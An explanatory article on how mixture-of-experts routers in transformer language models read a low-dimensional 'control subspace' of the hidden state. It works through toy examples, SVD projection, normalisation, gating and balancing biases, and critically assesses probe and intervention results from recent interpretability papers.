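# Low-dimensional control subspaces in transformer language models and their role in routing

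## What do routing and a control subspace mean in a language model?

A large language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Almost every current model is a transformer, a stack of layers that repeatedly update a long list of numbers for each token. A final step turns the list into a prediction. In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) of every layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits part of each layer into many separate sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so developers can add parameters without adding much computation per token. MoE is now the dominant design, and *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the ten highest-ranked models with disclosed architectures on the benchmarking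 site Artificial Analysis were all MoE models.

A router usually chooses the experts. It is a grid of numbers that converts the token's list into one score per expert, and the experts with the highest scores run. The list has thousands of entries, but the router produces a few dozen scores, or a few hundred at most, so many changes to the list leave every score the same. The directions of change that can alter the router's choice make up the control subspace.

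### The residual stream

The list of numbers is a vector, and its length is the model's width. In gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI whose parameters anyone can download, the width is 2,880. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a list that the model learned for that entry of its vocabulary. Each layer then does two things to it. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer, made of simple units called neurons, transforms what is already there. Neither overwrites the vector. Each computes a new list of the same length and adds it on, so that at any depth

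hidden state = embedding + everything the attention heads have added + everything the feed-forward layers have added.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel that all the layers communicate through and that does no processing itself. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding a vector. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) stresses that the sum is exact, though older models have one more term, for the token's position. One can therefore work out how much of any hidden state came from each component.

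Many components share the residual stream's limited dimensions. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each attention head uses only a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can write to subspaces that do not overlap. What a component writes stays in the stream until a later component cancels it.

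A few recent models work differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that widens the residual stream into several parallel copies and mixes them before each layer. Each layer's input still has the ordinary width.

### Directions, subspaces and a router with three experts

Suppose a toy model has a hidden state of only three numbers, and an MoE layer with three experts. The router's matrix has one row per expert:

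| Expert | 1st number | 2nd number | 3rd number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The router scores each expert by multiplying the expert's row by the hidden state entry by entry and adding the results. For the hidden state (1, −1, 1), expert A scores 1, B scores −1, and C scores 1 − 1 = 0. Changing the hidden state's last entry doesn't change any score, because every row has a zero in that position.

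A *direction* is a fixed way to change a vector, such as "raise the first number and lower the second by the same amount". A *subspace* is everything one can reach by combining a given set of directions. Here, changes to the first two numbers form a plane. *Projection* replaces a vector with the closest vector in a subspace. Projecting the hidden state (1, −1, 1) onto the plane gives (1, −1, 0) and leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 1). In the toy model, the plane is the control subspace, (1, −1, 0) is the router-visible part of the hidden state, and (0, 0, 1) is the router-blind part.

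The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions it responds to. The toy router has three rows but a rank of two, because C's row is the sum of A's and B's. A matrix with 32 rows has a rank of at most 32, however long the rows are.

The invisible direction in the toy case is easy to find because it is one of the three entries. In a trained model, the control subspace is tilted relative to the entries, so we can't isolate it by crossing some of them out. The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) handles this general case by breaking a matrix into a set of perpendicular input directions. Each direction has a strength, called its singular value, which is how far the output moves when the input moves one unit in that direction. For the toy router, the direction in which the first two numbers rise together has strength 1.73 (the square root of 3), the direction in which one rises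 as the other falls has strength 1, and the remaining direction has strength 0. Ye and colleagues apply the SVD to each layer's router to separate the directions that affect its output from those that don't.

Adding the same amount to every expert's score doesn't change which expert scores highest. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore count only directions that change the scores relative to one another. The number of these directions is at most one less than the number of experts. The maximum is two for the toy router and 31 out of 2,880 dimensions, or about one percent, for gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts in each layer.

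### What happens inside an MoE layer

In an MoE transformer, the experts are small feed-forward networks that replace the ordinary feed-forward layer. In this example, the earlier toy model runs two experts per token (k = 2), and the hidden state is (4, −4, 4).

1. The layer normalises the hidden state, rescaling it so that its entries have a typical size of 1. This gives (1, −1, 1).
2. It multiplies the result by the router's matrix. The scores are 1, −1 and 0.
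3. It keeps the k highest scores, here those of A and C. B does not run.
4. A and C each process the whole normalised vector, including the entry that the router could not read.
5. A function called softmax turns the two surviving scores into positive weights that sum to 1, here 0.73 for A and 0.27 for C. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the total to the original (4, −4, 4).

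If the normalised state had been (−1, 1, 1), B and C would have run. If it had been (1, −1, −1), A and C would have run again with the same weights, but their output would probably have been different, because the experts process the whole state, including the router-blind part.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes this same sequence at full size, in models with a width of 2,880. A linear router scores the experts, and the model keeps the top 4 of 32 (of 128 in the larger model) and applies a softmax to those four scores only. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) took the softmax over all the experts and then ran only one, despite an earlier conjecture that a router could learn only by comparing at least two. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a sigmoid instead of a softmax. Both functions preserve the order of the scores, so neither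 on its own affects which experts are chosen.

The number of experts has grown, and the experts have shrunk. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, argued that with only 8 or 16 large experts, each one has to hold very different kinds of knowledge at once. They cut each expert into smaller ones and ran proportionally more of them, which costs the same and allows far more combinations: choosing 2 of 16 experts can happen in 120 ways, choosing 8 of 64 in about 4.4 billion. Most later models follow them. These are the six that Ye and colleagues studied:

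| Model | Width | Experts per MoE layer | Experts chosen per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 128 | 8 |
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 8 |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 1,536 | 62 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,048 | 64 | 6 |

GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V2-Lite also have *shared experts*, which run for every token regardless of the router's scores. Dai and colleagues introduced them to reduce redundancy, since tokens sent to different experts may need some of the same knowledge, and without shared experts several routed experts will each learn their own copy of it. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) calls shared experts optional in the standard recipe of 2026, and both the larger Qwen3 model and Beam omit them.

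Some MoE layers have no learned router. In the first few layers of *DeepSeek-V4*, a fixed function of the token's ID determines which experts are used. These layers have no control subspace because the hidden state doesn't affect the choice.

### Keeping the experts busy

A router trained only to reduce prediction error tends to collapse onto a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early on gets more training, so the router scores it higher and sends it even more tokens, while the others barely train. Uneven loads also waste hardware, because developers spread the experts over many chips and most of them sit idle until the busiest one finishes.

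The classic remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce alongside its main objective. Fedus and colleagues wrote it as

penalty = α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N),

where N is the number of experts, f is the fraction of tokens that went to an expert, P is the average probability that the router gave that expert, and α sets how much the penalty counts. With four experts and perfectly even use, every f and P is ¼, the bracket comes to ¼, and the penalty is α. If one expert takes everything, the bracket comes to 1 and the penalty is 4α. The counts f jump in whole tokens, which gives training no slope to follow, so the correction works through the probabilities P. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without getting in the way of learning language.

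The balancing loss can interfere with training, though, and many newer models balance mainly by other means. They give each expert a bias, a number added to its score when experts are selected but not when their outputs are weighted. After each batch, training raises the bias for experts that received too few tokens and lowers it for those that received too many. *DeepSeek-V4* and the *Beam Model Technical Report* both describe combining this method with a version of the balancing loss that evens out expert use within each text. DeepSeek gives that loss a small weight, while Beam's developers give theirs a relatively large one to keep the experts balanced even on text unlike the pretraining data.

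Balancing matters to the control subspace because it may affect what the router reads. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) considers a simplified case in which every hidden state is one common vector plus independent variation. It proves that if a router nearly minimises a simplified balancing loss, the common vector must add the same amount to every expert's score, so it doesn't affect which experts are chosen. Evidence from real models only partly supports this. The paper found that the router suppressed the direction that tokens share in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, but not in Trinity-Mini, which was trained without one. However, the two models also used different training algorithms (AdamW and Muon), so the comparison can't establish that the loss caused the difference.

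### The other kind of routing

In dense models, which have no experts to choose between, people use "routing" to mean attention. At each position, an attention head computes a short vector, the query, from the current token's hidden state and compares it with another short vector, the key, from each token the head can see. Tokens whose keys match the query well get large weights. The head also computes a value vector for each of these visible tokens and adds a weighted mix of the values to the current token's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that choosing tokens and moving information are separable operations, since one set of matrices determines which tokens a head reads from and another determines what information it moves from them.

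A router selects parameters, while an attention head selects positions, and every head runs for every token. Both select using a low-dimensional projection of a wide hidden state. In gpt-oss, each query has 64 numbers, computed from a hidden state of 2,880. But an attention score depends on two tokens, and a head takes a weighted mix of positions, whereas a router leaves most experts out entirely. These differences make it harder to say which part of a hidden state "controls" the computation in a dense model.

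### Reading a hidden state, and testing the reading

A space of 2,880 dimensions has room for only 2,880 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are *nearly* perpendicular. Models appear to use these directions to represent many more features than they have dimensions, with slight interference between the features. Researchers call this superposition, and it makes single units hard to interpret. A neuron or expert is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to only one.

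One way to separate the features is to use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The rebuilt hidden state never quite matches the original, but the hope is that each direction represents one intelligible concept. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* that these directions can span many neurons.

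A simpler method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label (the language, say, or which expert ran) from hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, but the model may not *use* it. The MoE router provides an unusually clear example. Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict a layer's top-scoring expert from only the router-blind part of the hidden state, which by construction cannot affect the router's scores. The probes were still right about two-thirds of the time, because this part and the part the router reads describe the same token, so the first contains information about the second.

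In an intervention, researchers change the hidden state, let the model continue running, and measure the effect. Wang looked for directions that line up with what many attention heads read and write, and deleted a two-dimensional subspace from the residual stream. In six models, this destroyed 82 to 96 percent of the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Prediction and intervention can also give opposite results. Labzin and colleagues compressed OLMoE's routing signal to various sizes, predicted it from one layer to the next, and replaced the real signal with the predictions. The two-dimensional version was the easiest to predict but did the most damage.

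### Three claims about the control subspace

Ye and colleagues argue that the routing signal occupies a small subspace. This follows partly from algebra, because the control subspace can't have more dimensions than there are experts. They also claim that a much smaller set of dimensions within that limit dominates the choice of expert, which only measurement can support.

They also claim that the signal changes from layer to layer, so that what a router reads at one layer matters little at the next, while the part the router does not read stays fairly stable. Some change is expected because each layer has its own router matrix, but Labzin and colleagues find that much of it follows a rule once they rotate the layers' coordinate systems into alignment.

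The boldest claim is that the narrowness of the control subspace shapes what the experts do. The argument is that if a single routing decision carries too little information for fine distinctions, those distinctions have to build up over several layers. Individual experts would then stay polysemantic, and the expert path, the sequence of experts that a token visits, would have a clear meaning. Ye and colleagues make a causal claim when they write that the changing signal "forces" this outcome, but there are other explanations of what experts end up doing. Wang and colleagues attribute expert specialisation to similarity between hidden states, which the router only passes on, while Zhou and colleagues find the specialisation in sets of neurons that spread across many experts.

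## How can the part of a hidden state that a router reads be separated from the rest?

A router computes its scores with a single matrix, so a change to the hidden state that doesn't affect any score for one token won't affect any score for other tokens. In an April 2026 paper, Ye and colleagues used this fact to split each hidden state into a "control" part, which affects the scores, and a "content" part, which doesn't. The split is computed from the router's trained weights, so it needs no data and has no settings to tune.

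Ye and colleagues made the split at every MoE layer of their six models, 199 routers in all. The smallest models have 7 billion parameters and the largest, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion. Their designs also vary. Granite-4-Tiny, for example, combines attention with Mamba2 layers, which carry information between tokens in a different way. The researchers needed data only to find out what each part contains. They ran about 2 million tokens of web text from the C4 and HPLT collections through the models and recorded the hidden state and the chosen experts at each layer.

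### From the router's matrix to a projector

Call the router's matrix R and the hidden state h, so that the scores are R times h. An expert's score is zero when h is perpendicular to its row, so a vector perpendicular to all the rows scores zero with every expert. The vectors that one can build by scaling and adding the rows form the *row space* of R. Any hidden state is the sum of one vector inside the row space and one perpendicular to it:

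h = h_vis + h_blind

R h = R h_vis + R h_blind = R h_vis + 0.

Computing h_vis takes some care, because the rows of a real router overlap. Projecting h onto each row in turn and adding up the results would count the shared directions more than once. The singular value decomposition gets around this by swapping the rows for perpendicular directions that span the same space. It writes

R = U Σ Vᵀ,

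where the columns of V are perpendicular input directions of length 1, Σ holds their strengths, and U holds the pattern of scores that each direction produces. Ye and colleagues drop every direction with a strength of zero and build a projector P from the rest:

P = V Vᵀ, h_vis = P h, h_blind = h − P h.

Multiplying by Vᵀ measures how far h extends along each remaining direction, and multiplying by V turns those measurements back into a vector with as many entries as h. Because the columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1, VᵀV is the identity matrix. So Vᵀh_blind = Vᵀh − VᵀVVᵀh = 0, and R h_blind = 0. This holds for any hidden state, up to rounding error.

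The projector is unique, but the directions in V can be chosen in many ways. Labzin and colleagues prove that any rotation of the coordinates inside the control subspace leaves the router's output unchanged if the matrix that turns coordinates into scores rotates with them. A single coordinate therefore has no meaning of its own, and comparing two layers requires aligning their coordinates first.

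Two hidden states can also be very far apart and still get identical scores, if they differ only in the router-blind part. Measurements by Wang and colleagues fit this. They compared pairs of tokens from 16 web texts at the middle layer of five MoE models. Pairs with similar hidden states always had similar scores, while pairs with very different hidden states only sometimes did. Directions that the router weights only slightly would produce the same pattern, so these measurements don't test the split.

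### A worked example

This example uses a router with three experts and a hidden state of four numbers, (2, 1, 5, 3), and ignores normalisation for now. The third column gives the scores. The last two columns show the result of adding (0, 0, 1, 0) to every row.

| Expert | Row | Score | Altered row | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 7 |
| B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 6 |
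| C | (−1, −1, 0, 0) | −3 | (−1, −1, 1, 0) | 2 |

The original rows have zeros in the last two positions, so replacing the 5 and the 3 with −40 and 700 leaves the scores at 2, 1 and −3. The matrix has rank two because C's row is the negative of the sum of the other two.

As with the earlier toy router, the decomposition gives one direction in which the first two entries rise together and another in which the first rises as the second falls. The hidden state's component along the first direction is (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0), with length 2.12, and its component along the second is (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), with length 0.71. Their sum, (2, 1, 0, 0), is the router-visible part, and the remainder, (0, 0, 5, 3), is the router-blind part.

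The altered router has rank three, and its row space now includes the third entry, so by Ye and colleagues' definition the router-visible part grows to (2, 1, 5, 0). But the third entry adds the same 5 to all three scores, so A's score is still 1 higher than B's and 5 higher than C's. If the layer runs two experts, A and B get the same softmax weights as before, 0.73 and 0.27.

### Subtracting what all the experts share

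Labzin and colleagues (September 2026) remove this harmless direction by subtracting the average of all the rows from each row before the singular value decomposition. The average of the altered rows above is (0, 0, 1, 0), so the subtraction restores the original router and returns the third entry to the router-blind part. Centred rows always add up to zero, so the last row can be computed from the others, and at most E − 1 dimensions matter for E experts.

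In four models with 32, 64, 16 and 62 experts, the centred router had measured ranks of 31, 63, 15 and 61, respectively, the largest possible in each case. When the router scores were rebuilt from the control coordinates alone, every layer of every model ran the same experts as before.

Ye and colleagues' definition and the centred one give subspaces that differ by only one dimension out of 32 or more, but they could give noticeably different estimates of how much of a hidden state is "control". In Wang and colleagues' account of load balancing, the vector common to all hidden states adds the same amount to every score. Where that amount isn't zero, the common vector lies partly inside the control subspace under Ye and colleagues' definition and entirely outside it under the centred one. The common vector can also be long, since Wang and colleagues found that in gpt-oss-20b the direction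 tokens share accounts for more and more of the hidden states in deeper layers.

### Normalisation

The worked example left out the normalisation that comes before the router. Labzin and colleagues define h as the vector entering the router. Ye and colleagues describe their vector as the residual stream before the feed-forward layer and do not discuss normalisation. Whether the vector is taken before or after normalisation matters because the usual method, RMSNorm, rescales the vector and multiplies each entry by its own learned number, called the gain.

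The normalisation gains change which directions of the raw hidden state the router reads. Suppose a router reads only the sum of two entries of the normalised vector. Raising one entry by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum unchanged. But if the gains are 1 and 2, the same change made *before* normalisation becomes a rise of 1 and a fall of 2, so the sum changes. A projector built from the router's matrix is therefore correct for the raw vector only if the gains are first multiplied into the matrix, though the normalised vector needs no such correction.

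The rescaling depends on the size of the whole vector, so if the part the router doesn't read is made longer before normalisation, all the scores shrink by the same factor. Their order stays the same, but the softmax weights become more even.

Lengthening the router-blind part can reorder the experts if the router also adds a constant to each expert's score. Ye and colleagues' formula has no such constant, but *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) gives a matrix plus a constant per expert as the standard form in today's open-weight models. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes the same arrangement in OpenAI's reference code for gpt-oss-20b. Suppose expert A scores 2, expert B scores 1, and only B has a constant, 0.8. A wins by 2 to 1.8. If a longer router-blind part halves both scores before the constant is added, B wins by 1.3 to 1. The guarantee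 therefore applies to the vector that the router multiplies. Editing the raw residual stream along a blind direction can still affect the choice slightly, because it changes the overall size.

### Gates and balancing biases

The gate, the function that turns scores into weights, differs between models. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes it for two of the six: Qwen3-30B-A3B uses a softmax and GLM-4.5-Air a sigmoid. Both preserve the order of the scores, but adding the same amount to every score changes the weights only with a sigmoid, which acts on each score separately and flattens out near 1 for large scores. In the worked example, it turns A's 2 and B's 1 into 0.88 and 0.73, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 55 and 45 percent. Adding 5 to every score brings both values to just under 1, so the weights become almost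 equal. The shared direction that centring removes would therefore still affect how a layer with a sigmoid gate mixes its experts.

A common shift can even change which experts run, depending on where the model adds its balancing bias. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that adds the bias after the sigmoid. If B has a bias of 0.1, A beats it by 0.88 to 0.83. After 5 is added to both raw scores, A has 0.999 and B has about 1.098, so B comes first. Centring the router would discard the information that causes this switch, so up to E dimensions can matter, rather than E − 1. *GLM-4.5* (2025), which introduced GLM-4.5-Air, also describes sigmoid gates with a balancing bias, so the tighter limit may not apply to that model. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the sigmoid with the square root of softplus, another rising curve that responds to a common shift. If the bias is added to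 the raw scores instead, a common shift cancels out, as Labzin and colleagues assume. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) analyses a router of this kind.

The router-blind part still has no effect on the current choice of experts. Gates act on scores, to which the blind part contributes nothing, and the biases in a finished model are constants. GLM-4.5's developers stopped adjusting its biases after 15 trillion training tokens. Because the choice depends on these fixed biases as well as the router-visible part, an expert with a large bias can run for a token even if its score for that token is mediocre.

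### How small the subspace must be

A model's specification is enough to work out the upper limit of one dimension per expert. These are the limits for Ye and colleagues' six models, before centring:

| Model | MoE layers | Experts over width | Share of the hidden state's dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 of 2,880 | 1.1% |
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 of 2,048 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 64 of 2,048 | 3.1% |
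| GLM-4.5-Air | 45 | 128 of 4,096 | 3.1% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 40 | 62 of 1,536 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 of 2,048 | 6.3% |

The share in the last column depends only on the number of experts and the width, which the developers set before training, so it doesn't show how these models organise themselves. A router with random weights would have a control subspace of the same size. OpenAI gave the larger gpt-oss model the same width as the smaller one but four times as many experts, which raises the share from 1.1 to 4.4 percent. The router in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* has 64 experts and a width of only 384, so it can read at most a sixth of the dimensions. For larger models, *GLM-4.5* lists 256 experts and a width of 7,168 for DeepSeek-V3 (3.6 percent), and 384 experts at the same width for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (5.4 percent).

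Training could have made the subspace smaller than the limit if it had made some experts' rows linear combinations of others. The ranks Labzin and colleagues measured show that this didn't happen in their four models, at least not exactly.

The subspace's share of the dimensions also differs from its share of the hidden state's length. In the worked example, the router-visible part has half the dimensions but only 5 of the 39 units of squared length. For vectors in random directions, the two shares would be equal on average if length is squared, at about 1 percent in gpt-oss-20b. In a trained model, the share of squared length could be higher or lower than this random average, and the difference would be a result of training.

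### What the 99 percent figure means

Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict each layer's top-scoring expert from the router-visible part and got about 99 percent right. They describe this as validating the decomposition, but such high accuracy is to be expected because the router-visible part contains everything about the hidden state that goes into the scores. A linear probe could get the answer by copying the router's own matrix and constants.

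The figure is still useful as a check on the procedure. If the researchers had projected the wrong vector, such as the raw residual stream in a model with very uneven gains, the probes would probably have been wrong more often. But the figure isn't evidence that routing is low-dimensional, since any linear router would produce the same result.

A comparison by Labzin and colleagues is more informative because its result was not guaranteed in advance. They took the directions along which hidden states vary most, using the same number of dimensions as the control subspace, and fitted a linear readout to predict the router's scores. These directions recovered between 41 and 80 percent of the chosen experts, depending on the model, while the control subspace recovered about 99 percent or more. So in these models the router's directions are not simply those with the most variance, and compressing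 hidden states in the standard way, by keeping only the highest-variance directions, would lose much of the routing information.

### Control that is also content

The chosen experts process the whole hidden state, so the router-visible part both selects the experts and forms part of their input. The division between "control" and "content" is therefore less clean than the names imply. In the worked example, swapping the first two entries gives (1, 2, 5, 3), and B replaces A as the top expert. B also receives a different vector from the one A would have received, so either change could be responsible for a change in the model's output.

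This complicates a suggestion by Ye and colleagues that perturbing the control signal could steer the choice of experts without corrupting the content. They leave open whether the separation survives in the model's later behaviour. The part of the vector that the router doesn't read stays intact at the moment of the edit, but the experts may depend on information the edit overwrote. So may every later layer, because the edited vector stays in the residual stream. To isolate the effect of routing, an experimenter has to change only the copy of the vector that goes to the router.

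The router-blind part can still affect routing in later layers. The next MoE layer has a different matrix, and if that matrix has a row such as (0, 0, 1, 0), the 5 that the first router ignored becomes a score of 5. Attention heads can also copy router-blind information to other tokens, and experts can turn it into something that a later router reads. Ye and colleagues' probes predicted the next layer's top expert correctly 65 to 75 percent of the time from the router-blind part, but only about 35 percent of the time from the router-visible part. They interpret this as a hand-off, in which experts use the current content to prepare the next control signal. That may be right, but the router-blind part has at least 15 times as many dimensions in all six models, which gives a probe far more information to use, and a successful prediction doesn't show that the next router used the same information.

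The projector also keeps every direction with a strength above zero in full, however weak it is. If C's row in the original example were (−1, −1, 0.001, 0), the matrix would have a rank of three, and the hidden state's entire third entry would count as router-visible. Yet that entry would change C's score by only 0.005, too little to change the order. A trained router has dozens of directions whose strengths may differ a great deal, and we can't tell from the algebra how many of them ever affect which experts run.

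## How many dimensions does a routing decision use?

A router may have dozens of directions available, but Ye and colleagues argue that it depends mostly on a few of them, because it gives the most weight to the hidden-state entries that already have the largest values. If so, each choice of experts would depend on far fewer dimensions than the router's rank allows.

### How much information a choice carries

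Picking one of 32 equally likely experts takes 5 bits, because five yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. gpt-oss-20b runs 4 of its 32 experts, and the 35,960 ways to choose them correspond to about 15 bits. The same calculation gives about 26 bits for DeepSeek-V2-Lite (6 of 64), 32 for OLMoE (8 of 64) and 40 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air (8 of 128). The weights on the chosen experts add more, since four weights that sum to 1 have three free values, which would add at most 12 bits if each were rounded to one of 16 levels. All these figures are upper limits, because a router that often picks the same experts together conveys less.

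Ye and colleagues call each routing decision "low-bandwidth" and conclude that it can't express fine-grained specialisation. Their probes cover only the top-scoring expert, which carries 5 bits in gpt-oss-20b and 7 in Qwen3. The full choice of experts can carry far more. In OLMoE it can carry 32 bits, about twice what it takes to identify one token in the model's vocabulary of roughly 50,000. So the number of bits alone doesn't rule out fine distinctions within a single layer.

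The number of bits in a routing decision doesn't directly determine how many dimensions it uses either. Suppose a router has to pick one of 32 experts, and the expert vectors and the hidden state all have length 1. With five dimensions, each expert can have its own pattern of plus and minus signs, and the expert whose signs match the hidden state scores highest, by at most 0.4. Two dimensions are also enough if the experts are evenly spaced around a circle and the hidden state points at one of them. But that expert then leads by only 0.02, so a slight change to the hidden state can change which expert is picked. If the router picks four experts instead of one, the circle forces them to be neighbours, so only 32 of the 35,960 possible sets can be chosen.

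Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, turn this trade-off into a general limit. Take two hidden states that lead to different sets of experts. Some expert i is only in the first set, and some expert j is only in the second. If the router requires a clear margin, i must beat j by that margin for the first hidden state and lose by it for the second. When all the vectors have length 1 or less, this is possible only if the two hidden states are at least one margin apart within the control subspace. Every reachable set therefore needs its own point, at a distance from all the others, and only so many points fit:

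number of sets ≤ (1 + 2/margin)^dimensions.

With a margin of 0.1, a router that can select every possible set of experts needs at least 4 dimensions to choose 4 of 32 experts and at least 10 to choose 8 of 128, though a trained router may not need every set. Wong and colleagues also prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log(E/k) is enough to choose k of E experts. For 8 of 128, that expression is already 177 before multiplying by an unknown constant, so it doesn't give a useful upper bound for current models.

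### Loud coordinates

To find out how many dimensions matter in practice, Ye and colleagues compared the loudness of each coordinate of the hidden state, meaning its average absolute value over about 500,000 tokens, with the average absolute size of the router's weights on that coordinate. They then calculated the correlation between the two across all the coordinates of a layer. The correlation averaged about 0.6, on a scale where 1 means that the quantities rise together along a straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. They describe this result as routers amplifying what is already loud.

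The strength of this pattern varies across models and layers. Among the layers the paper lists, the correlation ranges from 0.11 in an early layer of GLM-4.5-Air to 0.87 in a late layer of Qwen3. The average over the listed layers is about 0.43 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.76 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Ye and colleagues then trained probes to predict the top-scoring expert from only the loudest 2 percent of coordinates. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on a random 2 percent and averaged the results over ten draws.

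| Model | Experts | Coordinates in 2% | Coordinates in 5% | Accuracy from the loudest 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 58 | 144 | 57–78% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 41 | 102 | 48–57% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 41 | 102 | 50–60% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 62 | 31 | 77 | 37–72% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 41 | 102 | 47–61% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 128 | 82 | 205 | 31–41% |

The random coordinates gave 1 to 6 percent. At the middle layer of each model, accuracy rose quickly with the number of coordinates and then flattened out at around 2 to 5 percent of the coordinates. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that routing is low-rank.

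The signal is larger than the percentages suggest. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe given 2 percent of the hidden state had 58 coordinates, while the router's control subspace has at most 32 dimensions. At 5 percent, the probe had more coordinates than the control subspace has dimensions in every model except Qwen3. Qwen3 provides the best evidence for a smaller effective dimension, because the probe predicted the top expert about half the time from 41 coordinates, when the router could have used 128 dimensions.

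### Are the loud coordinates enough?

The probes don't establish Ye and colleagues' claim that the loud coordinates are "causally sufficient" to drive routing. A probe learns its own weights, and it can succeed because a loud coordinate tends to rise and fall with a quiet one that the router uses. A direct test, which would need no training, would set every quiet coordinate to its average value, run the model's own router, and count how often it selects the same experts. The probes also got the top expert wrong for 22 to 69 percent of tokens, depending on the model and layer, and they weren't tested on the other experts that run.

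The random baseline is also surprisingly weak. Probes trained on the entire router-blind part are right about two-thirds of the time, so information about the choice is spread widely through the hidden state, yet probes trained on 41 random coordinates do little better than guessing. Differences in scale between coordinates may be one reason. The probes use logistic regression, which often penalises large weights, and a coordinate that varies little needs a large weight to have any effect. Ye and colleagues don't report putting the coordinates on a common scale first, so part of the gap may come from the probes rather than the model.

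The correlation has a different weakness. A coordinate can have large values and large weights without affecting which experts are chosen. Suppose one coordinate is close to 10 for every token, and every expert has a weight of 0.5 on it. It adds about 5 to every expert's score, which leaves their ranking unchanged, but it still counts as evidence of amplification.

A few extreme coordinates could also produce much of the correlation. If loudness and router weights are unrelated across 2,000 coordinates, adding one coordinate that is 50 standard deviations above the rest on both measures raises the correlation from 0 to about 0.56. Outliers probably aren't the whole explanation, because Ye and colleagues also describe a clear upward trend in their plots, which use logarithmic scales that shrink such outliers. A rank correlation would be a better check.

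The normalisation gains also make the measurements harder to interpret. If the measurements come after normalisation, a coordinate may be large only because the model learned a large gain for it. If they come before, a small gain may shrink a large coordinate before it reaches the router. Training itself might also cause some of the amplification. In plain gradient descent, the update to a router weight is proportional to the coordinate it multiplies, so weights on large coordinates change more. AdamW rescales each weight's updates, which should reduce this effect.

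Finally, loudness depends on the choice of coordinates, but the control subspace doesn't. If a hidden state is (10, 0), its first coordinate carries everything. After a 45-degree rotation, the same state is (7.07, 7.07), and both coordinates are equally loud. Rotating the router's rows in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so a router that appeared to depend on one coordinate now appears to depend on two. The coordinates of a trained model aren't arbitrary, since normalisation gains and AdamW both treat each one separately. But "2 percent of the coordinates" still describes how the model stores its signal, not how many dimensions the signal has.

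### What the weaker directions do

Removing directions from the control subspace itself avoids the coordinate problem. Labzin and colleagues compressed OLMoE's routing signal, predicted it from one layer to the next, and counted how many of the eight chosen experts each prediction recovered. Random guessing would recover 12.5 percent of them.

| Dimensions kept | Chosen experts recovered |
|---|---|
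| 2 | 32% |
| 8 | 49% |
| 16 | 57% |
| 31 | 64% |
| 63 | 70% |

With all 63 dimensions, the prediction is 70 percent accurate. Two dimensions achieve nearly half of that accuracy, and 31 achieve about nine-tenths. The first few dimensions matter most, but accuracy keeps rising all the way to 63. An IBM model with 62 experts was even harder to compress.

The weaker directions seem to matter most for lower-ranked experts. Wang and colleagues removed directions along which hidden states vary little, then checked which tenth-layer experts processed each of 50,000 tokens of mathematical text. When they kept 1,200 of 2,048 directions, the top-scoring expert stayed the same for most tokens, but the sixth-place expert changed for more than 40 percent of them. Some of these changes may be harmless, because the same set of experts still runs if the fifth and sixth trade places.

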